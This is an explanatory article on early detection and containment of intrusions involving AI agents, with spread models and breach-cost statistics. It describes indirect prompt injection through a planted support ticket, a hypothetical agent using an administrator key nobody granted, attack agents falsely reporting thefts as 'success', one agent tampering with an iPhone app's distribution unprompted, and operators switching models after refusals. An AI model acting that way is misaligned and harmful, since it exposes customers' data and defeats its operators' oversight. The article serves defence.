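# Detecting and containing intrusions early when AI agents are involved, and what delay costs

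## What early detection and containment mean when AI agents are involved

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, lasting from the first entry until the defenders remove that access. Much of computer security aims to keep intruders out, while detection and containment deal with those who get in. Detection means noticing the intrusion. Containment means stopping it from spreading or doing further harm before the defenders have fully removed it. Security teams have long tried to do both early because they expect an intruder with more time to reach more systems and leave more to repair. AI agents, which use a language model to act on other systems, complicate that reasoning. The agent doing the damage may belong to the attacker or to the company itself.

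### An ordinary intrusion, hour by hour

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, sorts them into fourteen stages. The first is reconnaissance, the third is initial access, and the last two are exfiltration and impact. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* defines exfiltration as stealing data and impact as disrupting or destroying it. Few intrusions go through every stage.

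In an invented case, a caller posing as the IT help desk talks an employee into giving up her password at 9:00 on Monday, and the intruder logs in to her laptop. The laptop is the foothold, the first system or account an intruder holds. The intruder finds an administrator's password in an old script and at 9:45 uses it to log in to a file server. This is lateral movement, going from the foothold to other systems or accounts. Over the next three days the intruder gathers customer records into one archive, then sends it out of the network on Thursday night. At 9:00 the following Monday, an analyst notices that the server has sent out far more data than ever before. By 11:00 the team has disabled both accounts and disconnected the server. The team needs until Friday to find and undo everything the intruder changed.

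Breakout time is the time from first entry to the first lateral movement, which is 45 minutes in the example. *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019), from the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the company promoted the measure so that defenders could compare their own response times with it. Dwell time runs from first entry to detection. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, describes it as the days an attacker is present "before being detected". In the example it is seven days. Containment follows quickly, two hours after detection, but this is more than three days too late to protect the customer records.

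CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, while *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Published median dwell times leave out the worst cases, because an intrusion that nobody discovers has no recorded dwell time.

After the phone call, the Monday intruder needed only working passwords and no malicious software. MITRE notes that intruders who use legitimate credentials and a network's own tools may be stealthier than those who install their own. Detecting this kind of activity is even harder when agents are involved.

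### What an AI agent is, and what its tokens open

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can also act on systems. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it the tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the action and updates its record of the task, repeating these steps until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused.

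A tool call is one action an agent requests through software, such as reading a file or sending a message. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around the model carries it out, so a defender can use that software to record, hold or refuse the call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that operators treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and check its output before anything executes it.

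Most services act on a call only if it includes a credential. Often this is an access token, which typically works for anyone who presents it until the token expires or someone revokes it. MITRE lists stolen application tokens as a means of lateral movement because they let an intruder skip the usual login. Kutscher describes attackers in 2025 who broke into software vendors, took keys and tokens, and used them to enter the systems of the vendors' customers.

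Now consider a software company with an AI agent on its support desk. The agent holds four tokens:

- one for the ticket system, where it reads customers' complaints and writes replies;
- one for email, with which it reads the support mailbox and sends from the support address;
- one for the code repository, where it looks up known faults and proposes fixes;
- one for cloud storage, where customers upload their log files.

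A customer writes that an export has failed. The agent reads the ticket, fetches the customer's log from storage, finds the error message in the code and emails an answer. Those four tool calls use all four tokens, and none required approval. To save effort, the company issued a storage token that opens every customer's folder, although answering a ticket requires only that customer's folder.

An agent's reach is the set of systems and data it can access. This agent's reach is the contents of all four services, regardless of what the current ticket requires, and anyone who gains control of the agent gains the same reach. The Monday intruder spent 45 minutes finding a second credential. Someone steering the support agent starts with four credentials, so moving from a ticket to another customer's files takes a single tool call, and breakout time shrinks to the time between two calls. The move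 also doesn't look like a break-in, because the storage service receives a valid token from an agent that reads files there all day.

In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containing the risk ahead of efficiency, according to a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish.

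### Three cases that call for different responses

An attacker may run an agent from outside. An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents plan and carry out stages of an attack, and to its victims it looks much like a human intruder. For instance, an attacker's agent tries passwords from an old leak until one opens an employee's mailbox, then searches the mail for more passwords. The company's own support agent plays no part in the attack.

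The defenders cannot switch off the attacking agent, because it runs on someone else's machines. They can close the entry point, revoke the stolen credentials and search for other footholds, as they would against a person, but they may face many attempts at once, with less time between them. In an assessment that covers events only up to the end of 2025, Kutscher still traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures and did not count 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

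The company's own agent may also start following an attacker's instructions, which makes it a hijacked agent. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection works because a model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker leaves the text in a web page, email or document for an agent to find. In their example, a coding assistant downloads a public project and obeys a line in the project's description telling it to fetch and run a harmful program. They judge existing defences, such as cleaning the input and marking off untrusted text, helpful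 but not yet reliable.

A support ticket contains an ordinary complaint followed by a line telling the agent to email other customers' log files to an outside address. The agent reads the ticket and sends the files, using its own valid tokens.

Here the company owns the agent and can stop it within seconds. Stopping it does little by itself to contain the intrusion, because the ticket is still in the queue and a restarted agent will read it again. The defenders have to revoke the tokens and then find the planted text, including any copy the agent has saved in its notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends revoking a compromised agent's credentials at the start, since replacing the model does not end the incident.

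In the remaining case, an agent exceeds its task and takes unauthorised actions without an attacker directing it. Suppose the support agent cannot open a log file it needs, finds an administrator's key in the code repository and uses the key to open the file. The customer gets a correct answer, but the agent has used access that nobody gave it.

This still counts as an incident under the definition in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). That definition, taken from American federal law, includes violations of security policy and does not require an outsider. With no intruder to shut out and no planted text to look for, the defenders need to replace the exposed key and work out what else the agent opened with it. They also need to change the task or the permissions that led to this, because every other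 copy of the agent with the same setup may do the same thing.

Official schemes divide the field differently. CAISI's notice covers attacks on agents, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for example by satisfying the wording of a goal in an unintended way. It excludes attackers' use of agents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, proposes two classes: AI under attack, and harm through misuse or malfunction. The second class includes both a state's AI-driven hacking campaign and an agent's own overreach. This grouping may be adequate for counting harms, but it is less useful to the person on call, who would handle those two incidents in nearly opposite ways.

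The person on call may not know at first which case it is. Suppose the log shows that the support agent's token was used to read 400 customers' files in a minute. A thief could be using a copy of the token, an attacker could be steering the agent through a planted ticket, or the agent could have decided that a thorough answer needed 400 files. Revoking the token is a sensible first step in all three cases, but the steps after that differ.

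### The argument for stopping early

The simplest argument for early detection and containment assumes that harm grows with time and that detection can happen early enough to matter. If both are true, noticing and acting sooner reduce the damage. CrowdStrike (2021) claims that defenders who respond within the breakout time minimise both cost and damage. CrowdStrike sells detection, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for NIST and who have no product to sell, also want organisations to find incidents earlier in an attack.

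If H(t) is the harm done by time t after entry, containing the intrusion at time T₁ instead of a later time T₂ avoids H(T₂) − H(T₁). In the Monday case, most of the harm came when the archive left on Thursday night. Moving containment from the second Monday to the Friday before would have saved almost none of the stolen data, while moving it to Wednesday would have saved all of it. The first premise therefore requires that harm still be growing when the defenders could realistically act.

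With agents, the curve of harm over time can jump almost at once or rise steadily. If the hijacked support agent emails the files on its second tool call, nearly all the harm occurs within seconds, and only a check before that call could prevent it. If the agent instead gives a slightly wrong refund on every ticket, harm builds up steadily, and each hour of earlier detection prevents about the same amount.

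Nelson and colleagues identify a difficulty with the second premise. Signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when its impact may also be much larger. Early detection therefore means acting on weaker evidence, which brings more false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that a detector flags. If the support agent makes 20,000 harmless tool calls a day, a 0.1 per cent rate produces 20 false alarms and a 1 per cent rate produces 200. If the company halted the agent at every alarm, it could barely run its support desk.

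Speed is also a problem. CrowdStrike urges security teams to detect a threat within one minute, understand it within ten and respond within sixty, but sixty minutes is already about twice the average breakout time in the company's later figures.

Waiting can also be useful, and some organisations steer an intruder into an isolated environment and watch to collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to gain further access or compromise other systems, and they recommend discussing the plan with the legal department first. They also warn that too shallow a search can leave the incident running unnoticed on other targets, so a team that cuts off one account in the first minute and then stops looking may have contained very little.

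### The incident response cycle

The guide by Nelson and colleagues, the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, replaced the 2012 edition in April 2025. The earlier edition described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and work after the incident. When it was written, incidents were relatively rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new edition spreads the work across the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). NIST lets organisations use whichever model suits them. The six steps below combine the old phases with the new Functions.

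| Step | NIST Functions | At the company with the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | List the four tokens and decide who may revoke them at night |
| Detect | Detect | Record tool calls, look for unusual ones, declare an incident when the evidence meets set criteria |
| Contain | Respond | Pause the agent and revoke its tokens |
| Remove | Respond | Delete the planted ticket, close the entry point, disable any account the intruder used |
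| Recover | Recover | Restore files from backups that staff have checked, issue narrower tokens, watch the restarted agent |
| Learn | Identify (Improvement) | Change the permissions or the task that let it happen |

Defenders can also detect intrusions with a decoy, or canary, which is a fake credential, file or system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it raises an alarm. For containment, Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software take some actions automatically, such as isolating an infected machine, while human responders can still choose actions themselves. Their guide also recommends sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them, rather than waiting until the incident is over.

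NIST has not decided how much of this must change for AI. At their workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance is sufficient. They plan separate work on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI.

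Researchers have also tried running the cycle inside the agent. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks the state of the environment after each step the agent takes. When a rule detects an incident, the agent follows that rule's instructions to stop the harm and restore a safe state, then derives a new rule that screens its later plans for the same mistake. This brings detection down to the scale of single tool calls, the same scale as the support agent's breakout time. But because the check comes after the step, it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent. The design also relies on the agent to make the repairs with its own tools, and an agent that is following someone else's instructions may not do so.

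## Working out how far an intruder gets in a given time

The harm an intrusion has done at any point depends largely on how many systems the intruder has reached. That number can grow faster and faster, because each system the intruder breaks into may provide a way into others. The speed of this growth determines how much an hour's delay matters.

### Why one system leads to the next

People and programs leave credentials wherever they work. A laptop stores passwords, a server stores the key it uses to read a database, and old mailboxes often contain both. Machines also tend to accept connections from trusted machines on the same network, so an intruder on one can reach others that are inaccessible from outside.

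In October 2026 Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China, gave an AI agent a 2022 export from a Greek government body's mail server. The file contained authentication keys that apparently nobody had replaced. The agent used them to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes. One user's sent mail contained settings for the VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff into the internal network from outside. The agent combined these settings with a VPN key, which its operator said came from a 2024 leak, and entered the internal network, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

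Human intruders work in much the same way. ITPro's *A notorious hacker group is ramping up cloud-based ransomware attacks* describes how Storm-0501, a ransomware group, attacked a company with several subsidiaries. The group took over a server that copies staff accounts from the office network to the cloud, and used it to list the cloud's users and their roles. It then tried to sign in as several privileged users, but failed because the company required a second proof of identity. So the group moved through the subsidiaries' networks to another such server, found an administrator account that lacked the second check, and reset its password.

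Most of this work is unnecessary when an agent is hijacked, because the intruder starts with everything the agent's tokens give access to. An intruder who hijacks the support agent can also get beyond its four services if, for example, the code repository contains a key to a fifth.

The closest measured case involves ordinary applications with the same kind of standing permission. ConnectWise sells software that IT firms use to manage their clients' systems. Its Cloud Backup application had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own area of a shared cloud service). In October 2026, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, got hold of ConnectWise's application credentials.

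Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations more than 151,000 times without getting in, but made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four of the stolen application credentials. Those credentials did not require a user to sign in. Huntress, a security company, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it counted more than 300 tenants where sign-ins from the attackers' address had succeeded. The figure of 2,250 tenants in many accounts of the attack counts attempts.

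ConnectWise first noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and found the misuse of its application identities on the 17th, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Two days is quick compared with most intrusions, but the attackers could already use every permission that customers had granted the application. An AI agent with tokens for its customers' systems would expose those customers in the same way.

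### A worked example of spread

Suppose every system an intruder opens gives access to two more, and finding and using this access takes 30 minutes. The intruder starts with one system, holds 3 after half an hour, and holds 31 after two hours. If each step takes five minutes instead, the intruder holds 31 systems after 20 minutes.

More generally, let b be the average number of new systems that each newly opened system yields, and let s be the length of a step. After time t the intruder has completed n = t/s steps and on average holds

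N = 1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ

systems. When b is not 1, this sum equals (bⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1). The table gives the totals for three values of b.

| Steps | Time at 30 minutes a step | Time at 5 minutes a step | Systems held, b = 2 | Systems held, b = 1 | Systems held, b = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
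| 3 | 1½ hours | 15 minutes | 15 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 31 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 40 minutes | 511 | 9 | 2.00 |

With b = 2, a team that needs an hour to respond would find the slower intruder in 7 systems. The faster intruder would have completed 12 steps in that hour and, in theory, would be in 8,191 systems.

Defenders can lower b before an intrusion. Segmentation divides a network so that each system can connect only to the few others it needs. Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. The support agent, for example, would get a storage token limited to the data of the current ticket's customer.

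If these measures cut b to one half, the intruder holds about 2 systems on average after four steps, and that average never rises above 2 however long the intruder stays. Whenever b is below 1, the average total approaches 1/(1 − b). This limit doesn't depend on the length of a step, so a faster intruder only approaches it sooner. Even at b = 0.9, the limit is 10 systems.

Containing the 30-minute intruder after half an hour instead of two hours saves 28 systems. Cutting b, the average number of further systems each compromised system yields, from 2 to one half saves 29 over the same two hours, without a faster response. Some intrusions will still spread further than the average. If each system has an even chance of yielding exactly one more, about one intrusion in 32 reaches six systems or more.

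The example is unrealistic in several ways. Networks are finite, but the formula gives more than 33 million systems after two hours at five minutes a step. Growth also slows well before an intruder runs out of machines, because more and more of the credentials they find are for systems they already hold.

Intruders also aim at particular targets, and a count of compromised systems doesn't reflect what those systems do. The Monday intruder from the first example wanted customer records and needed only one move to get near them. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 went after backups, the services that control logins, and the software that runs virtual machines. Encrypting the storage beneath that software disables all its virtual machines at once. An intruder who reaches that storage on the second step may do more damage than one who has taken over 31 laptops. The number of systems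 an intruder controls can also jump, because a domain administrator account controls every machine in a typical Windows network.

The formula also assumes that the intruder works on all newly opened systems at the same time, which one person can't do. A person who works through one system every half-hour, gaining two more each time, holds 9 systems after two hours instead of 31. AI agents come closer to working on them all at once. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the group's agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel" and changed approach when one failed.

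### What the published speeds measure

The best-known figures for intruders' speed come from security companies, and they measure different things. CrowdStrike reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65 per cent faster than the year before. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the intruder began taking data out within four minutes of getting in.

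The announcement of these figures does not include the number of intrusions averaged or the company's method for timing them. The average also leaves out intruders who never got past the foothold, because their intrusions have no breakout time. It therefore measures how quickly successful intruders move but does not measure how often intruders succeed.

CrowdStrike (2026), a later report, covers the first half of 2026 and describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group targeted data in online business applications connected to a single company login. With that setup, one account may give the thief access to everything they want, so breakout time hardly matters.

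Across more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT staff under false identities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) adds that organisations that detected the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those that learned of it from outsiders took a median of 25. Slightly more than half detected it themselves.

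The 22 seconds in that title is the median time between one group gaining entry and passing the access to another, which happened in 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. The first group now often installs the second group's malware as part of the original infection, so there is little left to hand over. The figure reflects this change in how criminals divide their work and does not measure how long an intruder needs to move between systems. In one hand-off, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first activity in the network. That group went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware.

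Because the hand-off is short, a minor malware alert may mean that a more dangerous group already has access. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority.

The same intrusion can have a breakout time of half an hour and a dwell time of two weeks. Two weeks contain 672 half-hours, and no intruder spends all of them spreading. Many get what they need early and then wait, copy data slowly, or keep their access for later. Spies in particular have reason to do little once they are in, because every extra move risks detection.

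Kaspersky, a Russian security company, documented slow and fast phases in one campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to Help Net Security, the attackers broke in by hand through a database server, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Next they installed a program that took its commands from a language model on their own server. Within two minutes the program had secured its access and examined the machine, and it then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later the attackers moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in less than an hour. They took over domain administrator accounts three to four days after installing the program.

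A defender who noticed the break-in during the quiet fortnight would probably have had far less to clean up, but by the final hour there was almost no time to prevent anything. Defenders can't tell in advance how long such a quiet period will last.

Both companies' figures come from their own caseloads, which are not random samples of all intrusions. Organisations tend to call in outside investigators for serious incidents, so an intrusion that local staff stop on the first machine may never enter Mandiant's data. CrowdStrike reports what its own analysts observe. Investigators may also be unable to calculate a reliable dwell time if the logs don't go back to the start of the intrusion. Kutscher describes a backdoor that attackers kept on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90.

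### Intrusions run by AI agents

The 2025 figures mostly describe human attackers. Since August 2026, attackers have also used ARTEX, a framework for attacking systems with AI agents that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July. Its developer, who goes by Autumn-27, intended it for penetration testing, in which security staff attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the developer closed the code in October, after CrowdStrike connected it to a breach at a South Korean finance company, but that other users had already made more than 12,000 copies.

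ARTEX has no built-in language model, so the operator connects one, often a cheap Chinese model such as DeepSeek, and sets a goal. A main agent then divides the work among planning and working agents, which keep what they learn in a shared record. Attackers use several similar frameworks, including PentAGI, CAIRN, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, which was the framework in Kaspersky's case.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a campaign Google investigated that overlaps with the activity of Storm-0940. The attackers usually needed about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access in the victim's systems, and the fastest case took 15 minutes, as relayed by the Japanese technology publication @IT (2026). Both times come from that one campaign, so they may not hold for ARTEX in general.

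Microsoft found that in several cases Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. This interval includes the break-in, whereas Google's begins after it. The FBI repeated the three-hour figure in a warning of 13 November, and International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) says the FBI gave it as the fastest case, not an average.

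Microsoft also reported a much quicker theft, which again relied mainly on a valid credential. An agent searched GitHub for credentials that developers had published by mistake, found one that worked, and took data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys. The sequence took five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

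These times don't show that agents get through a single network faster than skilled people do. Criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to make their first lateral movement, and at that pace they could make about eight in four hours. Deep access also comes later than the first lateral movement, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fair test would time people and agents on similar networks with the same starting access.

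The difference in the rate of individual actions is much clearer. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a person types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Google's investigators saw 27 events in 23 seconds as agents checked what they could do in an Amazon cloud account. In Microsoft's cloud, agents took under half a second to test a storage area by writing to it and deleting what they had written, @IT reports.

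An intruder's reach doesn't grow in proportion to these rates, because many commands only search or fail, and agents can get in one another's way. In one intrusion, errors in the log suggested that several agents working on the same goal had overwritten each other's work. The agents rebuilt their tools and tried again.

### How many targets, and how many failures

Agents let a few people attack many organisations at once, and the evidence for change is strongest here. Vapor Panda used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, though an operator still gave instructions at decision points. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably one person based in China. Two of the banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against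 South Korean Banks* (2026).

The number of Vapor Panda's attacks that succeeded is less certain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity after the break-in at nine organisations, which is the safer minimum. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but The Vanguard USA notes that this number includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

Server counts are an even weaker guide to the number of attacks. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 servers and estimated that they represented about 815 separate installations. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* notes that some of those may belong to legitimate researchers. Other installations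 sit behind firewalls, where scans can't find them.

Check Point's most useful evidence comes from ten servers whose operators had left their databases exposed. Its researchers could read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages, including failures that attackers don't usually publish. IT-Online describes a campaign to steal cryptocurrency in which the operator set 292 objectives and then gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, recorded 230 findings and got into databases and other systems. The operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a service had returned the word "success", but the operator's wallet showed no transactions.

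The victims of such a campaign still have to remove the intruders. An agent searching for one cryptocurrency wallet found cloud credentials that let it alter files for an iPhone application. It realized it could tamper with the software's distribution, made a change and checked that it had worked, although nobody had told it to attack the supply chain. The original file was later back in place, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited, but the application's owner would have had to find out what the agent had accessed or changed.

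Another operator had more success, running two ARTEX servers for about two weeks against ten businesses that sign iPhone applications outside Apple's official channels. The operator obtained more than 300 signing certificates, three of which passed every check the agents made. Check Point estimated that the language models cost $700 to $1,500. At that price, an attacker can tolerate a very high failure rate.

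Ordinary defences caused some of the failures. Google's investigators found that some cloud operations failed because the stolen account lacked permission, and that security software on the machines blocked attempts at lateral movement. In Storm-0940's password guessing, account lockouts stopped almost 98 per cent of the activity. Microsoft found that most of the group's targeting attempts failed, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Refusals by the language model were a weaker obstacle. In the databases Check Point examined, the only refusals came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive models.

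### What changed and what did not

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) concludes that these frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. By then, CISA had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Microsoft and Google reached the same conclusion from their own cases.

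In terms of the worked example, the frameworks shorten the step and increase the number of intrusions under way at once. If the techniques are the same, b should stay roughly where it was, and the measures that lower it should still work. However, an agent that tries every credential on every system may find openings that a person would miss or not bother with, which would raise b even though each technique is old.

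CISA recommends both segmentation and least privilege, but it doesn't estimate how much either one slows an intruder. Google's cases show that missing permissions can stop an agent, but not how often they do. Such controls were weak or missing in a breach at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. A researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and got into an internal sales application. Help Net Security reports that the application was reachable from the internet, accepted a predictable credential, and didn't limit how much data one user could extract.

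Agents have also shortened the time defenders have before an intrusion starts. Google found a server running a framework that compares a web application's code before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixes, then writes and launches an attack without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) calls this the first such case Google had seen. As recently as September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quoted the same Google researchers as saying they had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks in the wild.

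The frameworks are currently easier to detect because they "trade stealth for speed", according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI makes a similar point but warns that defenders may have little time to coordinate a response before the attackers finish. In its October report, Google expected stealthier, fully autonomous attacks to begin within three to six months. That forecast is a good reason not to build a response plan that depends on attackers being easy to detect.

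### How long a defender has

For an intrusion from outside, a reasonable limit is 15 minutes from first entry to the first containing action, such as disabling an account or isolating a machine. This is about half of CrowdStrike's average breakout time and matches the fastest case in Google's ARTEX campaign. With b = 2 and 30 minutes a step, the intruder would still have only the initial foothold after 15 minutes. At five minutes a step, the intruder would have 15 systems, which is serious but may still be few enough to search.

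Finding the intruder's other footholds takes longer. Three hours is a sensible target, since Storm-0940 reached privileged access in less time than that in several cases, and intruders in the campaign Google timed usually took about four hours. Neither limit guarantees safety, and both are judgements based on a small set of published cases, many of which the companies probably chose because they were striking.

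Most organisations take far longer than 15 minutes. In Mandiant's caseload, organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, so asking analysts to work faster will not be enough. The first action has to be automatic, or something the person on duty can do without waiting for permission. CISA advises organisations to name in advance who may carry out containment actions that managers have approved and staff have tested.

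Some intrusions will happen too fast for any limit of this kind. The 27-second breakout, the five-minute theft from the key store and a hijacked agent's first harmful tool call would all be over before a 15-minute response began. The company with the support agent therefore has to decide beforehand which folders its storage token opens and which calls the surrounding software should hold until someone has checked them.

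## Estimating what delay costs

A company needs an estimate of what delay costs to judge whether it's worth paying to be able to start containing an intrusion within 15 minutes, day or night. The best-known figures come from an annual study conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and sponsored and published by IBM. In that study, organisations with long breaches lose more than those with short ones, but it's much less clear how much of the difference comes from the delay itself.

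### What IBM and Ponemon measured

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. On average they took 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

That total of 247 days is far longer than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations. IBM publishes means, which a few very long cases can pull upwards, and many of the breaches it counts involve no intruder. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, which includes an employee leaving a database open by mistake. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 23 per cent of the latest breaches to human error and 22 per cent to IT failures.

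Ponemon's researchers interview people who dealt with each breach and sort the costs into four categories. The 2025 edition gives these averages, which add up to that year's total of $4.44 million:

| Category | What it includes | Average cost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management, briefing executives | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
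| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, discounts, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Telling regulators and the people affected | $0.39 million |

In 2026, detection and escalation together with lost business came to about $3.18 million, or 63 per cent of the total, as SecureWorld reports.

Accounts of the 2026 study use the figure of $6 million for different averages. In IBM's announcement, it is the average cost of malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* wrongly presents it as the average for all breaches. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), $6 million is the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. IBM's *AI‑powered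 adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the unrounded figure for model inversion, $6.07 million, and $5.89 million for prompt injection.

None of these figures measures the cost of an intrusion run by AI agents. Deepfake impersonation made up 45 per cent of the AI-driven attacks, and AI-written malware and phishing made up 19 per cent each, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Baker Donelson. The prompt injection figure is more relevant to hijacked agents, but it covers only some of the 21 per cent of breaches, or about 126, that targeted AI systems.

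### Do long breaches cost more because they are long?

In the 2026 study, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million and those that lasted longer cost $5.65 million, a difference of $1.33 million. In 2025 the averages were $3.87 million and $5.01 million, a difference of $1.14 million. Baker Donelson describes a strong correlation between duration and cost. SecureWorld attributes the gap "almost entirely" to how fast each organisation found and closed the breach.

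The published averages don't justify that conclusion, because short and long breaches tend to be different kinds of breach. The 2025 edition breaks down both time and cost by how the breach began:

| How the breach began | Days to identify and contain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by an insider | 213 | $3.62 million |
| System error | 216 | $3.61 million |
| Stolen credentials | 246 | $4.67 million |
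| Phishing | 254 | $4.80 million |
| Supplier or supply chain | 267 | $4.91 million |

Breaches through a supplier lasted 54 days longer than those caused by an insider's mistake and cost $1.29 million more. That difference in cost is larger than the one between breaches lasting under and over 200 days that year. Delay is unlikely to explain all of it. After a mistake, there may be nobody copying the data, whereas a thief who came in through a supplier chose the target and wants its data. The 200-day comparison doesn't separate these cases.

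Breach size could have the same effect, since a breach that touches more systems takes longer to trace and also costs more. Suppose small breaches always cost $4 million and large ones always cost $6 million, however long they last. If 16 per cent of the short breaches and 82.5 per cent of the long ones are large, the short breaches average $4.32 million and the long ones $5.65 million. This is exactly the gap IBM reported, although delay adds nothing to the cost of any breach in the example.

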